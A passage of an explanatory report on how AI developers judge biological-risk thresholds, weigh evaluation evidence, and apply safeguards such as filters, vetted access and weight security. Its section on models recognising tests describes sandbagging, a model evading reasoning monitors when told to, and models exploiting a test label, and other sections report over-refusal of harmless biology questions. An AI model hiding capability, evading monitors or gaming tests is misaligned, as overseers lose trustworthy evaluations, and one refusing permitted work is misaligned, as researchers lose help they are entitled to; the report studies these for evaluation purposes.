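1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If ten teams all fail, each team's chance of success could still be as high as 26%, because ten teams with that chance would all fail about one time in twenty. With 100 failures and no successes, the upper limit falls to 3%. Even a 1% chance might matter for a weapon that could kill millions, and evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row to rule that out.

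An easier way to rule out an ability is to show that the model lacks a skill the ability requires. For example, a model that cannot predict what a biological sequence will do could not replace an expert whose work depends on such predictions. Passing a test of that skill proves much less, because the expert's work also requires other skills. Anthropic therefore describes its CB-2 tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. The tests were most useful while models failed them. Mythos 5.1 does well on them, so they no longer help to rule out CB-2, and Anthropic has to rely on what experts saw in the exercises.

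When the evidence neither proves an ability nor rules it out, the developer has to choose whether to risk overestimating or underestimating the model. Anthropic chose caution on CB-1 but not on manipulation, which it assesses under a separate framework for meeting legal requirements. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for the second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. Those are good reasons to doubt the score, but they don't show that the model is below the tier. If Anthropic had followed its CB-1 approach, it would have treated the model as having reached that tier.

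### The main rulings since 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse for the first time. Anthropic later explained that this was a precaution. The model's test results had improved, including in the trial of written plans described earlier, and the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background.

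Two months later, OpenAI made its first High ruling in biology and chemistry. The ruling, published in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* on July 17, 2025, applied to a model that could browse the web, run code and do multi-step research. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice, so this ruling was also precautionary.

OpenAI still applied the High rating as a precaution when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although it had more evidence by then. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of OpenAI's four tests of laboratory knowledge, if refusals are counted as correct. The company said further trials in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

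OpenAI used four tests of biological design to decide whether Astra had also reached Critical. Three were new, and OpenAI set their warning levels partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
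| How well virus proteins work with animal cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four levels, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. This is a reasonable way to rule out the threshold if an attacker would need these design skills and the tests measure them well. OpenAI is less sure that the tests measure them well. It calls the levels preliminary and expects to change them.

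Anthropic has found CB-2 harder to rule out with its newer models. In June 2026 it ruled that Mythos 5 was below the threshold but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It ruled the same way on Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that are only loosely relevant. The main evidence he quotes for that ruling is the low feasibility scores in the large exercises described earlier.

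OpenAI published its most recent threshold decision on November 17 in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both models are High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to reach High for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not reached eleven weeks earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Sol, released on the same day, remains below that level.

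Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting this. He saw little change in biology, where results fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical ones. He doubts that the models should be rated Critical in biology, but says he is not very confident of that.

Google publishes its assessments in separate safety reports, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). According to Google DeepMind (2025), an assessment starts with early-warning tests, moves to a broader analysis of the model's abilities, and ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. This decision is separate from whether the model crossed a threshold, since good safeguards could make the risk of a very capable model acceptable.

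### Should a company name the deciding score in advance?

Mowshowitz complains that in the Mythos 5.2 ruling, Anthropic named no result that would have triggered CB-2. He says the company collects a lot of data, sees that the numbers have gone up and then decides by feel. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions. But each model is only modestly better than the last, so there may never be a release that gives the company an obvious reason to change its answer.

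The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 ruling agree that the model is probably below CB-2, but they also think the ruling depends too much on subjective grading. They expect exercises that take this much of experts' time to become impractical as models improve faster. They want new automated tests aimed at the real obstacles to an attack, and point out that Anthropic had added none for CB-2 since May.

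Anthropic says that, in general, it cannot yet specify which tests would decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that since February 2026 the company has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. In its ruling on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also said that automated tests are short and designed to bring out particular skills, so they may miss general improvements that make all biological research more productive, as well as the complications of using a model in real research.

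The results for Mythos 5.1 are a good argument against letting an automated score decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The model beat most of the human participants in Dyno's test but wrote laboratory plans that no laboratory could follow, so a rule based on that test would probably have given the wrong result.

Anthropic could name a result in its human exercises that would count as crossing the threshold, since graders already mark each plan for feasibility. For example, it could announce that if most teams scored at least 7 out of 10, it would treat the model as having reached CB-2 unless it published a specific reason not to. Any such number would be uncertain because there are few teams and graders differ, but Anthropic could still publish it as provisional.

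Because CB-2 has no numerical cutoff, Anthropic can choose its reasons for a ruling after seeing the results. It cited four weaknesses in placing Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, two of which it had not cited for Mythos 5. The new weaknesses may be real, and a company should report them. But every model will have some weaknesses, so critics need to know beforehand which ones a model would have to overcome for Anthropic to rule that it had crossed the threshold.

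Developers can publish numerical levels for their tests, as OpenAI has, but these levels may do little to bind them. OpenAI announced the levels for its three new tests in the same document as Astra's scores, so outsiders can hold only later models to them. It may also retire two of the tests on which Astra exceeded the High level. Anthropic has stopped running its automated tests of AI research to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because recent models beat the best human results on many of them. Dropping a saturated test makes sense, but if developers replace every test that models pass with a harder one, passing will never count as crossing the threshold. A developer that retires a test should therefore say what it concludes from models having passed it.

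### Weak elicitation

A model's score depends on both what it can do and how well evaluators used it. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on capability because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software could reveal more.

Anthropic's RNA test shows how much the set-up can affect a model's results. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in a second version of the test, which gave it eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, 24 hours of computing instead of two, and twice as much text to work with. Based on the cost of a specialist's time and of the model's computation, the outside reviewers estimated that people had between two and ten times the model's resources in the standard version. An attacker with money could exceed the standard limits.

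Removing safeguards can also distort a result. Anthropic suspects that the version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards showed some weaknesses more strongly than the released model. Anthropic says that using this version in the exercises that decided the CB-2 ruling modestly reduces its confidence. In the later exercises with Mythos 5.2, teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which could have lowered their results for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

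Mistakes in a test can also raise scores. OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of its models had inferred how many correct answers to expect in a protein test from a label in the test's software that included the phrase "single_true". The company is retiring that test. Evaluators can find errors like this by reading a record of what the model did, but the record doesn't show what the model would have done with a better set-up, so weak elicitation is harder to correct.

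### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Evaluators assume that a model performs as well as it can. That assumption is less safe if the model can detect that it is being tested and has some reason to do badly. For example, a model might deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions. Its training to refuse dangerous work might also make it less thorough, even if it doesn't openly refuse or intend to underperform. Either would make the model look less capable than it is.

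Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, which he already considered highly aware of them. A model that recognises a test may not hold back, and could even try harder, as students usually do in an exam. Recognition is a more direct problem for tests of propensity, where a model may behave well only because it believes someone is watching.

The main defence against a model deliberately underperforming is to monitor the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform and avoid detection in tests, the model did so without the monitors catching it. The tests don't establish whether it ever underperforms without being told to. Anthropic found no cases of deliberate underperformance when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. But it also found the model unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning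 contains, which makes the absence of suspicious reasoning less reassuring.

This uncertainty makes small declines hard to interpret. Mowshowitz worries that GPT-6.2 Astra may have scored slightly lower on biology because it held back, although he says this comes more from a general concern about sandbagging than from the scores. More frequent refusals or ordinary variation could also explain the decline. Evaluators can narrow down the explanations by testing a version with no trained refusals and, as Anthropic routinely does, by testing several versions from the same training run. A sudden drop in one dangerous subject while related harmless skills kept improving would be a reason to investigate.

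### Who checks the developers?

Outside testers provide the most direct check because they can repeat the measurements. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. SecureBio received updated versions of the model on November 6 and finished its report on November 13, four days before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

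GPT-6.2 Astra's test results give little sign that it was systematically hiding its knowledge of biology, because its scores rose on some tests and fell on others compared with GPT-6 Astra's. It scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, up roughly three points, and did about as well on a new version that is harder to pass with shortcuts. It improved slightly on a test about human pathogens but did worse on tests of molecular biology and rare specialist knowledge.

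SecureBio also found that an early version of the model, with its separate content filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests in a test on evading DNA screening. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI corrected it before release by supplying a version that refused every request.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on its funding and its access to the model. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests and takes no payment from others, and it never accepts funding that depends on the results. It publishes these arrangements and discloses when it had too little access to judge a model properly. It also reviews its work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent outside assessments.

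Outside organisations can test a model without reviewing the developer's ruling on whether it has crossed a threshold. Under the framework it uses to meet legal requirements, Anthropic brings in external evaluators, whose findings contribute to its decisions about risk and release. For example, METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. In the biology work, Dyno graded the sequence tests and the Frontier Design Group helped run the crop-protection exercise. However, Anthropic named no organisation that had checked its conclusion about CB-2, and the reviewers criticised this gap.

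Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports, which cover all of its models together, get closer scrutiny. METR reviewed the automated-research section of the February 2026 report with access to material that Anthropic had not made public. It published both the original review and an updated version, with an account of the differences. Such reviews can challenge the reasoning as well as the measurements, as METR's did, but they may be published well after the models they cover are released.

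Readers without special access can check only what a company publishes. In 2025, researchers proposed a reporting standard called STREAM, initially for chemical and biological tests. Under it, developers should explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results influenced their decisions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. Good reporting helps readers spot a weak argument, but they still can't see a result that the company left out.

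Auditors with access to internal records could look for such omissions. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. They will be able to examine a ruling like the one on CB-2 only if those standards cover how a company reaches its conclusions about risk.

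## What changes once a model has crossed a threshold?

When a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, or can't rule that out, it tries to make the model harder to misuse and harder to steal. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives these as the two aims of the safeguards that came with Claude Opus 4. The protections have also kept many biologists from using the best models for legitimate work. They can fail without anyone noticing, and they don't apply to models from other developers that anyone can download.

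### What each protection is for

| Protection | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Refusals | The model itself declines dangerous requests, because its developer trained it to |
| Filters | Separate, smaller AI systems check the conversation, so that safety doesn't depend on the model's judgement alone |
| Verified access | Researchers whom the developer has vetted can do sensitive work that it blocks for everyone else |
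| Account monitoring | Staff look for harmful projects spread over many requests that each seem innocent |
| Weight security | Controls on staff and computers keep thieves from copying the model's trained parameters, or weights |

Monitoring requires records: according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic has caught several attacks only by comparing many requests over time, and it is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some business customers don't want an AI company to hold their data at all. Anthropic's answer is to have customers keep the records in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves.

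Weight security matters because a thief could run a stolen model without the company's filters or monitoring. RAND ranks security by the strongest attackers it would probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 stops most routine operations by the world's most capable state hackers.
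- Level 5 stops most of the operations to which those states give top priority.

Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers, and Anthropic says no leading developer can yet stop either. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by Mowshowitz, notes that the company names level 4 in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also expects model theft to become more tempting as filters and customer checks improve, because a stolen copy would have neither.

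Filtering customers' questions would do little to reduce the risk from automated AI research, since much of the danger comes from work inside the company. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's plans for when a model crosses that threshold, which include ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for problems. He objects that these measures may address theft and misuse by staff but not the speed of progress.

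### Fable 5 launches with biology blocked

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions. When a filter fires, an older Claude model with weaker biological abilities answers instead. At launch, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards, including those for cybersecurity, triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Because that average covers all users, biologists could have triggered the safeguards in nearly every session even if most other users never did.

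Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests had shown the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. Building more precise filters first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Precise filters are difficult to build because harmful and useful work can look the same. For example, making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom.

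Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the launch drew a swift backlash from AI researchers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes harmless requests that triggered the filters and sessions that stopped mid-task. One user joked that Fable 5 still refused to explain human reproduction.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The change mostly helped doctors and people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic acknowledged that biologists could not yet use the model for professional research or drug development.

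Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives an idea of what those researchers were missing. Claude Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly half of its designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%. At those rates, a team that needed five working designs would have to test about 10 instead of 33 to 50. The filters don't take away all of that benefit, because researchers can still use Anthropic's Opus models, which contributed to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*.

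### The same model with fewer blocks

Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. At first those users were a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, so biologists did not benefit. In September 2026, with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic announced a Life Sciences Verification Program developed with the US government. The first scientists had already enrolled, but only organisations in the United States could use the model.

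For an earlier set of exemptions from its filters, Anthropic checked by hand whether an organisation was legitimate, followed company policies and kept its information secure. OpenAI runs a similar programme for selected institutions and considers their biosafety controls and what they intend to do. It admits that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

Vetting gives a developer evidence about the person asking, which a filter does not. However, it favours established institutions, so a capable scientist at a small foreign university may wait much longer than a drug company in Boston. It is also weakest against the technically skilled insider whom Musheno worries about, because that person would probably pass the checks.

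### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A model that refused every biology question would be safe but useless to biologists. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, therefore score refusals of hazardous requests and answers to harmless ones separately. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the test's 542 prompts for SecureBio and sorted them into three tiers:

- Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts) covers the narrow set of topics with the highest risk, which a model should refuse to discuss with general users.
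- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern (149 prompts) covers risky topics that a model should discuss only with verified researchers.
- Related Biology (144 prompts) covers harmless questions, including some that come close to a dangerous subject, which a model should answer for anyone.

The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. Individual models refused anywhere from 5.6% to 96.4% of the hazardous prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest refusal rate on hazardous prompts, answered only 76.3%. The harmless prompts it failed to answer were mostly close to a dangerous subject, so it was not avoiding biology in general.

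BioTIER records whether an answer contains what the user asked for, without checking whether the answer is correct or practical. A low refusal score therefore shows that a safeguard is weak, but not how much a malicious person would gain.

Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) added regular tests from October.

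| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Almost unchanged |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5% → about 80% | Slight rise |
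| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 to November 5 | About 99%, almost unchanged | 37.3% → 56.7% |

In one week, Opus 5.5 began to answer about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts without answering noticeably more of the hazardous ones. Better filters can therefore hinder science less without making a model less safe, at least on this test. Opus 5.5 still declined more than 40% of the harmless prompts.

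Gemini's improvement seems to come from a new or stricter filter. In May the model itself made every refusal, but by July a separate system was blocking almost all the prompts that Gemini did not answer. A developer can change such a system at any time without releasing a new model. The safeguard results in a system card may therefore be out of date within weeks, and if the judgement that a model is safe enough to release depends on those safeguards, they need regular retesting.

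### Eleven months without filters

In its Risk Report of August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had never run on conversations between its models and the contractors who help train them. The lapse lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

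A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters' blocking and the record of what they would have caught, so nobody saw any warnings. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers CB-1 covers.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises that tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

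The review is reassuring about widespread misuse but less so about rare cases. Staff could read only what Sonnet 5 had flagged. If a check of 30 of the 378 test transcripts found nothing, about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning, at 95% confidence. Mowshowitz also doubts that short conversations are safe, because someone who lacks a single piece of knowledge may need only one answer.

Anthropic raised its risk estimate. In February it had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low", without considering the contractors' platforms. It now says the risk in February was "low", and that the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. Mowshowitz agrees that the possibility of other gaps is the main worry. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic also found that a few contractors had been using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these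 models included Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

### Models that anyone can download

One company's safeguards do not cover another company's open-weight model, which nobody can monitor or recall once people have downloaded it. The Singapore Consensus estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months. There is much less public evidence about the biological abilities of open-weight models than about those of closed ones. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained the larger one further to find out how capable in biology it could become, and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. Open-weight models have improved a good deal since then.

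If open-weight models trail closed ones by 3 to 12 months in biology too, the best open-weight models of December 2026 roughly match closed models released between December 2025 and September 2026. Closed models from around those dates scored 48% to 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, more than 12 months ago, so models of similar ability are probably now available to download.

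Open-weight models have weaker safeguards even before users modify them. In BioTIER, gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal rate of these models, refusing 47.1% of hazardous prompts. The next two refused 37.1% and 33.4%.

Developers of closed models also worry that competitors will train copies on their models' answers, a practice called distillation, and release the copies without safeguards. Anthropic tested its defences against this by training models on Fable 5's output. The defences clearly reduced how much those models improved in coding and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed.

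### The case for openness

Openness benefits science. A hospital can run a downloaded model on patient records without sending them to anyone. Researchers can study how the model works, and scientists in countries that Anthropic's programme does not yet reach can use it without permission. A downloaded model also stays the same, so another laboratory can repeat an analysis exactly, whereas a company's hosted model may behave differently a month later.

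Most of these benefits do not require a model to know the most dangerous details. Marshall and colleagues suggest that developers leave the narrow top tier of BioTIER topics out of the training data. This would suit open-weight models well, because it is one of the few protections that come with the downloaded model. But a skilled team can restore some of the missing knowledge, as the retraining of Evo 2 on human viruses shows. The case for openness is therefore strong for most models, and weakest for the first one that would give novices or small teams an ability they could not get elsewhere.

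### Defences outside AI

Measures that don't depend on the model also work against attackers who use open-weight models. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine such measures that RAND proposed in August 2026. They aim to manage access to sensitive information, make materials harder to get (for example, by screening DNA orders), detect signs of misuse early and deter people from trying.

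RAND counts preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent, because an attacker who expects doctors to contain a disease quickly has less reason to release it. Preparation would also limit deaths if deterrence failed, and it helps against natural outbreaks, so spending on it is useful even if nobody attempts an attack.

Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, takes a position on biological data close to that of Bloomfield and colleagues. She proposes large public projects to produce new data, with the most sensitive sets open only to legitimate researchers. She told Owens that AI has "luckily" not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. If open-weight models stay 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, governments may have less than a year to prepare after the first closed model crosses a threshold. New laws and vaccine factories usually take longer.
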